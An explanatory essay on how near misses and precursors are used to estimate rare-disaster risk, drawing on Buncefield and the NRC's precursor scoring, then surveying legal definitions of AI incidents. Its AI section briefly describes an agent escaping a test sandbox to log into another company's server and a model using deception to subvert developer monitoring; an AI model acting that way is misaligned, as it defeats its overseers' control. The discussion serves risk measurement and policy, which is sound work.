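# Near misses and precursor events for advanced AI systems: definition, collection and use in estimating catastrophe risk

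## Why rare disasters are studied through near misses

A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have done so under slightly different conditions. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have collected and analysed near misses for decades, because their disasters are severe and too rare to learn from directly. Researchers, companies and regulators are now trying to do the same for advanced artificial intelligence. They are concerned with AI catastrophes, meaning mass death or comparably serious damage in which an AI system's own actions or a person's use of the system played a material part. None had occurred by October 2026, so nobody can estimate their likelihood by counting past cases.

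### What a clean record rules out

A record with no disasters still gives some information about how often they happen. If disasters arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would make this probability less than 5 percent. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T. Doctors know a version of this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication absent from n operations may still have a risk as high as 3/n, for n above 30.

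The AI record is about four years long if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year would be 53 percent, and four years without one cannot rule out any lower rate. Lowering the bound to 1 percent a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe. *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, a study of British train derailments by Quigley, Bedford and Walls, gives a probability of 0.6 that an event occurring once in 20 years on average will not appear in ten years of observation. Over four years, that probability is 0.82. The assumption of a constant rate is also weak, because the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is poor evidence about the present.

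Even for an event as common as a fatal road accident, it takes a long time to accumulate enough exposure (the amount of activity in which the event could have happened) to estimate its rate. RAND Corporation researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (3 divided by 275 million), according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com. They thought this driving might take hundreds of years.

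The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that people who use the upper 95 percent bound to be conservative can end up being the opposite, and recommends a full probability distribution for the unknown rate. For instance, someone who used 0.75 a year as the working rate of AI catastrophe might approve drastic countermeasures that are seriously dangerous themselves.

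### One accident and its parts

Disasters too rare to provide enough information themselves can also be studied through the steps that lead up to them. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. Staff watched the level on a gauge, and an independent high-level switch should have shut off the flow if the tank overfilled. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work, according to regulators (Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, *Buncefield*). Petrol spilled over and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service that August, and the switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, which its supplier had failed to communicate (Occupational Health & Safety, *Buncefield Report Faults PSM [process safety management] Failures*, 2011).

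A hazard is something able to do harm, in this case the petrol. A barrier is anything that can stop a sequence of events before harm occurs. The switch was one, and a worker who noticed that the reading had frozen would have been another. An initiating event starts a possible accident sequence. Here it was the gauge sticking during a fill, after which the level rose unseen. A degraded condition is a period in which a barrier is missing or weak but nothing has yet gone wrong. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, Buncefield had been in that state for months, with tanks operating without a working switch.

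If a tank's gauge sticks during filling and someone stops the flow in time, that is a near miss. "Precursor" is a broader term for any event or condition that forms part of a known path to a disaster, whether or not it came close to one. A stuck gauge is therefore a precursor even if the tank's cutoff switch worked. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) records that some people reserve "precursor" for the events that immediately precede an accident, while others include shifts in an organisation's culture. The definition of an AI near miss is also disputed.

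Most of this vocabulary carries over to AI. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only producing text. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems. A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning to flag or stop misbehaviour. Sandboxes and monitors are barriers, and a sandbox with a hole in it is a degraded condition even if no agent has yet escaped through it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network. The nearest equivalent at the depot would be measuring how much petrol the tank holds.

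Buncefield also shows what the lesser events are worth as numbers. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counted 14 gauge faults in three months. Over the same three months before the accident the depot had no explosions, and by the rule of three that excludes only rates above 12 a year. The 14 faults pin down their own rate far better, at about 56 a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 31 to 94. What connects the two is a simple product:

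rate of disaster = rate of precursor × probability that the precursor goes on to disaster

Suppose, for simplicity, that every fault came during a fill, that no worker ever noticed, and that a working switch fails once in a hundred demands. Overfills would then happen 0.56 times a year, or about once every two years. With a dead switch, they would happen 56 times a year. Staff evidently caught most of the faults, so the second figure is far too high, but a manager could still have seen the danger grow a hundredfold without waiting for an explosion. This method requires an estimate of the chance that a fault leads to an accident, and there are usually few observations to base it on.

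Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, compared several precursor-based estimators in simulation, on the premise that precursor data can help when accident data are sparse. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) demonstrates one method on the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident. Precursors can also expose a wrong assumption in a risk model, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the summary of a committee that compared practice across several industries. An analyst who treats two failures as independent will multiply two small probabilities and get a tiny one. If bad maintenance causes both failures, they will occur together more often than the model predicts, and the precursor record can reveal this before an accident does.

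Data on similar hazards can also help estimate the rate of an event that has never happened. Quigley and colleagues studied 59 kinds of passenger-derailment event, with 66 occurrences in six years and none for 54 percent of the kinds. They estimated each kind's rate as a weighted average of its own record and the pooled average, with a weight of 0.72 to 0.76 on its own record. A kind that had never happened therefore gets about a quarter of the pooled average instead of the zero that the raw count would give. On their figures, that is roughly 2 per ten billion miles, about a tenth of the rule-of-three bound. The method needs a family of comparable hazards, some of which have occurred, and AI catastrophe has no obvious family of this kind.

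### Why counting every minor event misleads

Safety managers have often pictured accidents as a pyramid, with a few disasters at the top and many trivial infractions at the base. William Corcoran, a nuclear-safety consultant, drew one in which each level is about ten times as common as the level above (Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*). He called the evidence for the factor of ten anecdotal. If the ratio held, the number of minor injuries would be an excellent gauge of the risk of death.

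In oil and gas drilling, the ratio of injuries to deaths has not stayed constant. Ashraf and Gwilt (2026), in *Multi-company analysis reveals concentrated risk patterns with serious injuries and fatalities*, give rates from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, a trade body. Between 2001 and 2025, recordable injuries, meaning those serious enough for an employer to log, fell by 89 percent, from 3.64 to 0.41 per 200,000 hours worked. Deaths fell by 74 percent, from 16.99 to 4.39 per 100,000 workers. Since 200,000 hours is a year's work for about 100 people, there were about 214 recordable injuries for each death in 2001 and 93 in 2025. Applying the 2001 ratio to the 2025 injury rate would have predicted 1.9 deaths per 100,000 workers, less than half the actual rate.

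These rates deserve some caution because contractors volunteer the data and the deaths are few. For 2019, IADC (2021) counted 1,146 recordable injuries and 8 deaths in about 361 million hours. Chance alone could easily have produced 4 deaths or 13, so the gap between two single years is weak evidence. But other sources show the same divergence. Ashraf and Gwilt cite a fall since 1993 of 72 percent in non-fatal injury rates and 32 percent in fatality rates across industry more broadly, and the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Serious Injuries and Fatalities* describes a steady decline in all injuries over 20 years while the serious ones levelled off.

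Some of the variation in counts of minor incidents has nothing to do with danger. In some comparisons, North American drilling operations had injury rates two to ten times those of other regions, and Ashraf and Gwilt could not tell how much of the difference came from safer work elsewhere and how much from different reporting habits. At Buncefield, IChemE notes, staff had stopped logging the regular gauge faults, so a falling count there would have been a bad sign. The maintenance contractor had scored well in an evaluation of whether its workers wore the right protective equipment.

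One remedy is to classify each event by how bad it could have been. For the drilling study, the consultancy DEKRA, where Gwilt works, applied a method from its 2013 research to 331 recordable injuries at five companies. Raters marked an injury as having serious potential if the same circumstances, repeated or slightly changed, could reasonably have led to a death or a life-altering injury. An earlier study of more than 1,000 incidents at seven multinationals, which Ashraf and Gwilt also cite, found serious potential in 21 percent of recordable injuries. At the drilling companies, two or three types of exposure, mainly workers being caught between moving equipment or struck by falling objects, accounted for 73 to 91 percent of the injuries with serious potential.

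The rating depends on what a rater finds reasonable, and the consultancy has an interest in the method's success. The sample also contained only people who got hurt, so it left out clear drilling near misses, such as a length of pipe that fell and hit nobody. Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, covers a wider range of events with its Precursor Indicator Model, which Collier, in *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model*, describes as a weighted calculation over a range of possible accident precursors.

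Corcoran and the drilling researchers seem to disagree about causes. Corcoran holds that infractions generally have the same causes as consequential events, while the drilling researchers hold that serious injuries differ fundamentally from minor ones. Both can be right about different events. A stuck gauge on a petrol tank can lead to an explosion, but a sprained ankle on a rig does not lead to a blowout, whatever harm either did that day.

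### Kinds of precursor, and seeing them in time

For Corcoran a precursor is a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse one. He asks why the worse one did not happen, and his answers separate the kinds. Sometimes an aggravating factor was missing, as on a launch day too warm for a weak seal to fail. Sometimes a safeguard worked. Often it was both, which gives his general formula:

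accident = precursor + aggravating factors − mitigating factors

In his scheme, a near miss is a precursor in which the only thing missing for a disaster was likely to occur, or the only remaining protection was weak. Running a red light at a busy junction is a near miss because another car could easily have been crossing. So is the steam pipe break at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s, when the workers happened to be at lunch. Calling a precursor a near miss therefore means judging that the second factor in the product above, the probability that the precursor goes on to disaster, was high.

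An accident can also be a precursor to another accident, sometimes a worse one. In January 2002, a woman died in an operating room at St. Raphael Hospital in Connecticut after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and three days later another woman died in the same room in the same way. When the submarine Squalus sank, rescuers saved half the crew. Corcoran blames the investigators for not asking closely enough what had kept the loss from being total. The submarine Thresher later sank, killing everyone aboard.

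People often recognise precursors only after the disaster. Every space shuttle launch on which hot gas leaked past the booster's O-ring seals was a precursor to the loss of Challenger. Concorde had about half a dozen recorded takeoffs with debris on the runway, burst tyres or both before the fatal one. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and operators misread the signs. A year and a half earlier, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also misread a stuck valve for a while, but they recovered. According to the National Academy of Engineering committee, they documented the event but told nobody outside the plant.

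Part of this clarity comes from looking back after the accident. The committee warned of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an accident that it should have looked likely all along. Investigators who start from a disaster will nearly always find precursors, and Corcoran concludes that disasters without them are rare. But starting from disasters does not show how many similar events ended without one, and estimating a probability requires that number.

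A precursor is ambiguous even to an honest observer at the time, because the failure is evidence of danger and the absence of an accident is evidence of safety. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam strikes had appeared on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs, and NASA came to regard them as inevitable or as an acceptable risk. By the rule of three, about 65 harmless strikes are still consistent with a risk of loss as high as about 5 percent per strike, which is very high for a crewed vehicle. Ten years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had calculated that foam damage was likely enough to merit attention.

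A reporting threshold set too high will miss events that matter, especially those nobody foresaw, while one set too low will swamp reviewers with false alarms. The committee added that precisely defining what to report may be impossible for new or immature technologies and for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. US nuclear regulators had such analyses for their reactors, so they could set a numerical threshold.

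## How the nuclear industry scores its near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has scored nuclear near misses since 1979. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme take an event that did no serious harm and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down. They use these scores to rank events by how close they came to core damage, and add them together to estimate how often core damage should occur.

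### How the programme began

In 1975 the NRC completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first probabilistic risk analysis of commercial nuclear plants. Its analysts used event trees, which start from an initiating event, such as a loss of electric power, and split at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

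The NRC then asked a review group, known as the Lewis Committee, to evaluate the study independently. In 1978 the group advised the commission to make more use of what had happened at plants, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). It recommended that analysts study potentially significant precursors with the same kind of analysis the study had applied to hypothetical accidents, and that peers review the results. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the commission started the precursor programme that summer.

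Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls this timing unfortunate. People urgently wanted to know whether more accidents like Three Mile Island were likely, so the programme concentrated on how close each past event had come to core damage and focused less on which kinds of precursor happened most often.

The first major report came out in June 1982 and covered 1969 to 1979. Reviewers went through about 19,400 event reports and kept 169 as precursors. They used two generic sets of event trees, one for each US reactor design, and each set covered only four initiating events. They calculated the probability that a piece of equipment would fail by dividing the number of observed failures by an estimate of how often tests or real events had called on it. The programme first used models of individual plants in its analysis of the 1994 events, when it had 75 models for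 more than 100 reactors.

### From event report to score

Scoring starts with the licensee event report. Federal law requires a plant's operator to file one whenever a safety function fails or degrades, or the plant departs from the terms of its licence. NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe, so Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute.

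Staff at Idaho National Laboratory screen the reports. They keep a report if the reactor shut down with complications, if the event was one that can start an accident (such as a loss of off-site power or a coolant leak), or if an important safety system could not do its job. They also keep it if the operator estimated the added risk at one in a million or more, or if the staff judge from experience that the event could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85 percent of reports.

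NRC analysts review the rest. They can dismiss some with a quick calculation using pessimistic assumptions, and others because the equipment, though degraded, could still have done its job. For the remainder, they adjust the commission's risk model of that plant to match what happened, including any equipment out for maintenance and any operator errors. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary probability of failing in the model. If analysts treated every success as certain, every score would be zero, because the core survived each time.

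NRC analysts first calculate the risk as if the crew could do nothing to recover, then allow for repairs and workarounds. They credit a backup system only if it was in place at the time, with a written procedure, trained operators and enough time to use it. A second analyst reviews each evaluation, and since 2024 the plant's operator has had 30 days to comment on every precursor before the NRC publishes it.

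The calculation takes one of two forms. If an initiating event occurred, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = probability of core damage, given the initiating event and whatever had failed

If equipment was out of action but nothing set off an accident sequence, they calculate the increase in core damage probability over the period when the equipment could not have worked:

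ΔCDP = probability of core damage in that period with the equipment out − probability in the same period with the plant in its normal state

The period begins when the equipment lost its function, which may be long before anyone noticed. A diesel generator that fails its monthly test may have been useless since the last test it passed. When a reactor shuts down while equipment is degraded, analysts do both calculations and keep the higher result.

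A degraded condition counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage (ΔCDP) by at least 10^-6, or one in a million. At 10^-4 the NRC calls a precursor "important", because the risk from a single event of that size generally exceeds what most plants' own models estimate for a full year of operation. At 10^-3 the NRC calls it "significant" and includes it in reports to Congress.

For initiating events, the lower threshold varies by plant. It is 10^-6 or the plant's own CCDP for losing its normal cooling without recovering it, whichever is greater. The commission uses this rule to keep routine shutdowns out of the count, but it can also exclude an event that scores higher than a precursor at another plant. On 21 March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, which cut off-site power to part of the safety equipment, and a diesel generator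 took over. Analysts scored the event at 6×10^-6, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10^-5, so it was not a precursor. Four months later a loss of off-site power at South Texas 1 scored 4×10^-6 and counted as a precursor.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and pumps have to carry that heat away. The pumps normally run on grid electricity. If the grid connection fails, diesel generators start up to power them. Suppose a plant has two generators and one backup pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, so it needs neither the grid nor the generators.

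The plant loses off-site power while generator A is out for repair. Three more things must go wrong before the core is damaged:

- generator B fails (probability 0.05)
- nobody restores power in time (0.2)
- the last pump fails (0.05)

CCDP = 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 5×10^-4

This is a one in 2,000 chance, which makes the event an important precursor but not a significant one. The real events had similar scores. Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas, lost off-site power for two to three hours in January 2012 and got the same score. In August 2011 an earthquake cut power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia while a steam-driven pump was out for testing, and then one of the diesel generators failed. That event scored 3×10^-4, or about one in 3,300.

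Now suppose that generator A is out for the same reason for 90 days, and the plant never loses off-site power in that time. If such losses occur 0.03 times a year on average, the chance of one in 90 days is 0.03 × 90/365, or 0.0074. Multiplying by 5×10^-4, the chance of core damage if power is lost while A is out, gives a core damage probability of 3.7×10^-6. Part of that risk would have existed even with both generators in service. Both would then have to fail, so the conditional probability would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 2.5×10^-5, and the risk over 90 days would be about 0.2×10^-6.

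ΔCDP ≈ 3.7×10^-6 − 0.2×10^-6 = 3.5×10^-6

This is also a precursor, though a minor one. It would be White (10^-6 to 10^-5) in the colour code for inspection findings, which the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page explains. An outage of about 26 days would have been enough to reach the precursor threshold.

Generator A was not working in either case, yet the CCDP is about 140 times the ΔCDP. The CCDP takes the loss of power as given, while the ΔCDP multiplies by the small chance of losing power while the generator was out.

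Overlapping failures add much more risk than their length suggests. If generator B had also been down for maintenance for one week, the conditional probability during that week would have been 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. That week would have added about 5.8×10^-6, more than the entire 90 days with only A missing. Analysts therefore search the plant's other reports, up to a year back, for failures that overlapped.

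### What the scores have shown

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors from 1969 onwards, and 41 of them had happened by the end of 1979. A few of the scores, together with two smaller ones for scale:

| Event | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, March 1975 | A cable fire knocked out all of the unit's emergency core cooling | 4×10^-1 |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Instruments failed and the steam generators dried out | 3×10^-1 |
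| Three Mile Island 2, April 1978 | Steam relief valves stayed open for about four minutes after a shutdown | 6×10^-3 |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 1×10^-3 |
| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | The reactor vessel's head leaked, and emergency cooling might have failed | 6×10^-3 |
| Wolf Creek, January 2012 | Switchyard faults cut off-site power | 5×10^-4 |
| South Texas 1, July 2024 | The plant lost off-site power and its generators started | 4×10^-6 |

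The Browns Ferry fire began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks around a seal in a firewall. Operators kept the core cool with pumps that were not intended for emergency use. At Rancho Seco, a drifting instrument showed water in steam generators that were running dry, so the operators did not hurry to refill them.

The most recent significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. Its score combines several faults found on different dates: cracked nozzles and a degraded reactor vessel head, an emergency sump that debris could have clogged, and pumps that might have failed while recirculating water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updated its list of significant precursors in July 2024, and the list has nothing later. A significant precursor would also appear in the NRC's annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. A recent edition, which includes a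 hospital case identified in July 2025, reports no events at commercial nuclear plants.

Lesser precursors are still common. In 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports. Screening removed 141 of them, and 9 of the other 24 turned out to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding for which the plant had issued no event report. Two of the ten scores were still preliminary. Six of the ten precursors involved emergency diesel generators that had been unreliable for 93 to 274 days, much like generator A in the example.

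There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. The commission found no significant trend within the decade and took that as a sign that plants were managing risk well. But with so few events, chance could easily have hidden a 30 percent rise or fall in the true rate between the first five years and the last five. Diesel generator precursors did reach 16 in the last three years, which ties the record.

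Many degraded conditions are found only years after they begin. Of the 90 found between 2009 and 2018, 23 had existed for at least a decade and nine dated from the plant's construction, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). The precursor count for a given year therefore includes only those found so far.

### From scores to a rate

The scores can also stand in for the accidents that have not happened. The simplest method is to add them up and divide by the reactors' total operating time, measured in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year):

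core damage rate ≈ sum of the scores ÷ reactor-years

In this formula, an event with a score of 0.01 counts as one hundredth of an accident. The first report estimated the accident rate for 1969 to 1979 at 2.3×10^-3 per reactor-year, or about one accident every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The analysis of 1980 and 1981 gave 1.6×10^-4, or about one every 60 years for the same fleet. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, protective features added after Three Mile Island, and fewer precursors in which one failure was linked to another.

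Most of the first estimate came from two events. The scores of the 41 significant precursors that the NRC now lists for 1969 to 1979 add up to 1.0, of which Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 0.7. The published rate of 2.3×10^-3 per reactor-year matches that sum divided by about 435 reactor-years, roughly the US fleet's operating time by then. The nearly 130 other precursors each scored below 10^-3 and could have added at most 0.13 to the sum. Without the Browns Ferry fire, the estimate would have been about 40 percent lower.

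Recent scores are just as lopsided. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both losses of off-site power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. If events of that size happen at a steady rate, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 per decade, so most of the decade's total could be too high or too low by a factor of three or more.

Small events hardly affect the sum. In 1985, 23 of the 63 precursors scored below 10^-6, and together they came to less than 8×10^-6. A loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse that June scored 10^-2, more than a thousand times their total. The programme therefore removed almost nothing from the sum when it adopted a cut-off of 10^-6, starting with the 1987 events.

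The NRC now publishes an index instead of the old rate. The index gives the average risk per plant from precursors each year. It spreads the risk from a long-lasting degraded condition over all the years the condition existed, rather than assigning it all to the year of discovery.

US commercial reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1980 without another case of core damage. The earlier estimate of 2.3×10^-3 per reactor-year implies about nine cases over that period, while the later estimate of 1.6×10^-4 implies about 0.6 and a roughly even chance of none. The record therefore fits the later estimate and not the earlier one. It cannot show whether the earlier estimate was too high or the plants became safer.

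Precursors let analysts estimate the accident rate sooner than they could have from accidents alone. When the 1980–1981 analysis came out in 1984, the fleet had run for perhaps 350 reactor-years without an accident since Three Mile Island. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only accident rates above about one in a hundred per reactor-year, some 50 times the precursor estimate.

### Double counting

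Adding up scores can count the same danger more than once. This can happen with maintenance, because the plant model already includes the chance that a generator is down for it (1.48 percent in the NRC's example). Suppose one generator was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 hours of that time. The model already allows for about 32 hours of maintenance over three months, so adding the 15 hours separately would count them twice.

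In another of the NRC's examples, the broken generator was out for 15 days and the other was in maintenance for seven of them. The model includes only about five hours of maintenance in 15 days. (The NRC gives 2.5 hours because it multiplies by 7 days instead of 15.) Analysts split the period into eight days with one generator out and seven days with both out. They set the probability of maintenance to zero for the first part and to one for the second, then add the two results.

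A larger problem appears when scores from many events go into one total. The illustrative plant, with both generators in service, has a true core damage probability of 2.5×10^-5 for each loss of off-site power. If analysts scored a large number of such losses, they would find:

- In about 90 percent, both generators start. The score is 2.5×10^-5, because equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing.
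- In 9.5 percent, one generator fails. The score is 5×10^-4.
- In 0.25 percent, both generators fail. The score is 0.01, or 0.05 if power also stays off too long and only the last pump saves the core.

The average score is about 1.1×10^-4, four and a half times the true probability, because the score for an uneventful loss of power already includes the chance that a generator would fail. When a generator does fail, that event adds its own, much larger score.

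The two types of score also overlap. Across many 90-day outages of generator A, the grid would fail in 0.74 percent of them. Each of those events would score 5×10^-4, adding an average of 3.7×10^-6 per outage. Nearly all the others would score a ΔCDP of 3.5×10^-6. The total is about 7×10^-6 per outage, roughly twice the real risk. The NRC keeps only the higher score for each event, which prevents one event from counting twice but does not prevent this double counting across outages.

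An analyst can avoid the problem by counting at a single stage. Both generators fail in 0.25 percent of losses of power, and multiplying this by the remaining probability of 0.01 gives the correct answer, 2.5×10^-5. But the other 99.75 percent of events then contribute nothing to the estimate, which defeats much of the purpose of collecting precursors. The Buncefield calculation involves the same choice, since an analyst could count stuck gauges or overfills but should not add the two.

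Double counting does not affect the ranking of individual events, and it leaves the trend in yearly totals intact if it inflates each total by about the same factor. But Sattison considers it inappropriate to read overall risk trends from the reports, because the selection criteria, modelling methods and level of detail changed so much in the programme's early decades.

The NRC is more confident that safety has improved since 1969, but it acknowledges two distortions in the data. Before 1992 its analysts used simplified calculations that may have overstated the risk of some events, which would exaggerate the improvement. Screening in the 1970s and 1980s usually dropped a failure if a backup remained, so the early counts are probably too low, which would hide some of the improvement. The NRC advises treating the precursor data as only one input to any conclusion about safety.

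### Dependence on the risk model

Every score comes from a model that analysts have adjusted to fit an event. In the worked example, generator B fails with probability 0.05 regardless of why A failed, but that probability could be far higher if contaminated fuel had disabled A. Raising it to 0.3 increases the CCDP from 5×10^-4 to 3×10^-3, which changes the event from an important precursor to a significant one. Observing the event would not settle which probability is right unless B was also called on to run.

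Human behaviour is at least as hard to model. A transformer failure at Byron 2 in January 2012 scored 10^-4, and the key question in that analysis was whether operators might have failed to recognise what was happening. At Browns Ferry 1 in 2010, a valve failure became a high-risk finding partly because the plant's own fire procedures told operators to cut the power. The NRC said those procedures multiplied the risk by ten to a hundred.

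The score also leaves out some of the evidence in a near miss. Suppose the last pump's failure probability of 0.05 came from one failure in 20 demands. If the pump then runs when the plant needs it, the record becomes one failure in 21, and the estimate should drop to 0.048. A long series of events in which the pump always worked would be good evidence that the plant was safer than the model's estimate, yet each event would still add to the total unless someone updated the model. Conversely, if a barrier fails more often than estimated in the model, the score of every event that depended on it should rise.

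The programme's defenders can reply that analysts check and update its models. Analysts are supposed to test how much a score moves when they change a doubtful assumption, and to record the most important uncertainties. Operators can challenge the result. Analysts also use what they learn from events to update the models, for instance on failures with a common cause. An assumption that is wrong by a factor of two also matters little for ranking events, because the scores run from 10^-6 to 0.4.

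The ranking can still mislead about which events deserve attention. The Davis-Besse event of September 1977, in which staff recovered after misreading a stuck valve, began the same way as the Three Mile Island accident. It scored 10^-3, just enough to count as significant, while Rancho Seco scored 300 times as much. A low CCDP can fairly measure how close one plant came to core damage but give little indication of how often the same sequence will recur elsewhere, or whether the next crew will read the instruments correctly. Sattison thought the programme neglected this information when it ranked events by CCDP alone.

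### Scenarios missing from the model

An event that does not fit the model may get no score. The 1990 analysis identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts did not score because the analysis was impractical or they lacked the information. In 1992 the figures were 27 and 51. The number of unscored events fell to 19 in 1993 and to none in 1997, as the models grew more detailed. For several years, then, analysts left more potentially significant events unscored than they scored, and nobody can say how much risk the unscored events carried.

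The plant models did not all include earthquakes until December 2017, or high winds until 2020. Most still do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, although the event with the highest score in the programme's history was a fire. Analysts therefore judge the risk from these fires and floods using other studies, often without giving a precise number.

Sattison argues that noteworthy events are useful even when analysts cannot map them onto the model, because they may show where the model is inadequate. This works only for events that people notice and report. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a system if its backup is available, so analysts can miss overlaps between such failures, although inspection reports fill some of the gap.

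Even with a complete set of reports, the programme's scores would leave out deliberate harm, because security-related reports do not go through its screening. The scores cover breakdowns, mistakes and natural hazards, so a nearly successful sabotage attempt would not add to the total.

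## Definitions of an AI near miss

Suppose an AI agent under test finds a way onto the internet, logs in to another company's server and leaves without damaging anything. Under US guidance from October 2026, this is a control incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it is probably a hazard. California would usually not require the developer to report it. Nobody has a risk model for AI like the NRC's models of nuclear plants, so definitions rely on words like "plausibly" and "foreseeable".

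### The main definitions

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms include injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A flaw in a sandbox can therefore be a hazard before any agent finds it. At Buncefield, by contrast, the hazard was the petrol itself. The OECD has no separate category for near misses, which count as hazards.

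The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, groups near harms with harms. It defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played a part. A separate class, issues, covers alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". For example, it is an incident if a self-driving car stops a metre short of a child because a passenger grabs the wheel, while a report that the car's software cannot see children at dusk is an issue.

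In hazard analysis, the engineering practice of tracing how a system could cause a loss, a near miss is an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have caused one under other conditions. Analysts decide at the start which events are losses, so an AI developer could count a model copying itself to an outside server as a loss, even if the copy harmed nobody.

The European Union's AI Act has a "serious incident", which must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

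- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not qualify as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does mention near misses, but a near miss alone does not create a duty to report. Signatories reporting a serious incident should describe related patterns they have seen, such as data on near misses, and near misses can also be a reason to revise a risk assessment. The EU could have adapted the existing definition in its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, whether because someone prevented it or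 for some other reason.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
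- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring"

The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

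Only the clause on deception covers events without harm. Stealing the weights of the most capable model in the world would not be a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The clause on catastrophic risk is also unclear about how much harm it requires. If a terrorist used a model to make a chemical weapon and killed three people, the attack would have risked far more than 50 deaths but caused only a small part of that harm.

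New York's legislature originally wanted a wider definition. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 included thefts of weights, critical failures of a developer's controls, and models acting without a user's request. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, provided they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a much weaker text and signed a compromise that December. Lawmakers were to rewrite it, largely to match California's language, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final act, signed in March 2026, shares some key definitions with California's, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

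The legislators won a rule that a New York developer must also report when it reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, while California requires a report only when one has definitely occurred. The New York rule covers a developer who suspects harm but cannot yet prove it. It does not help with near misses, where the developer may know what happened and that it hurt nobody.

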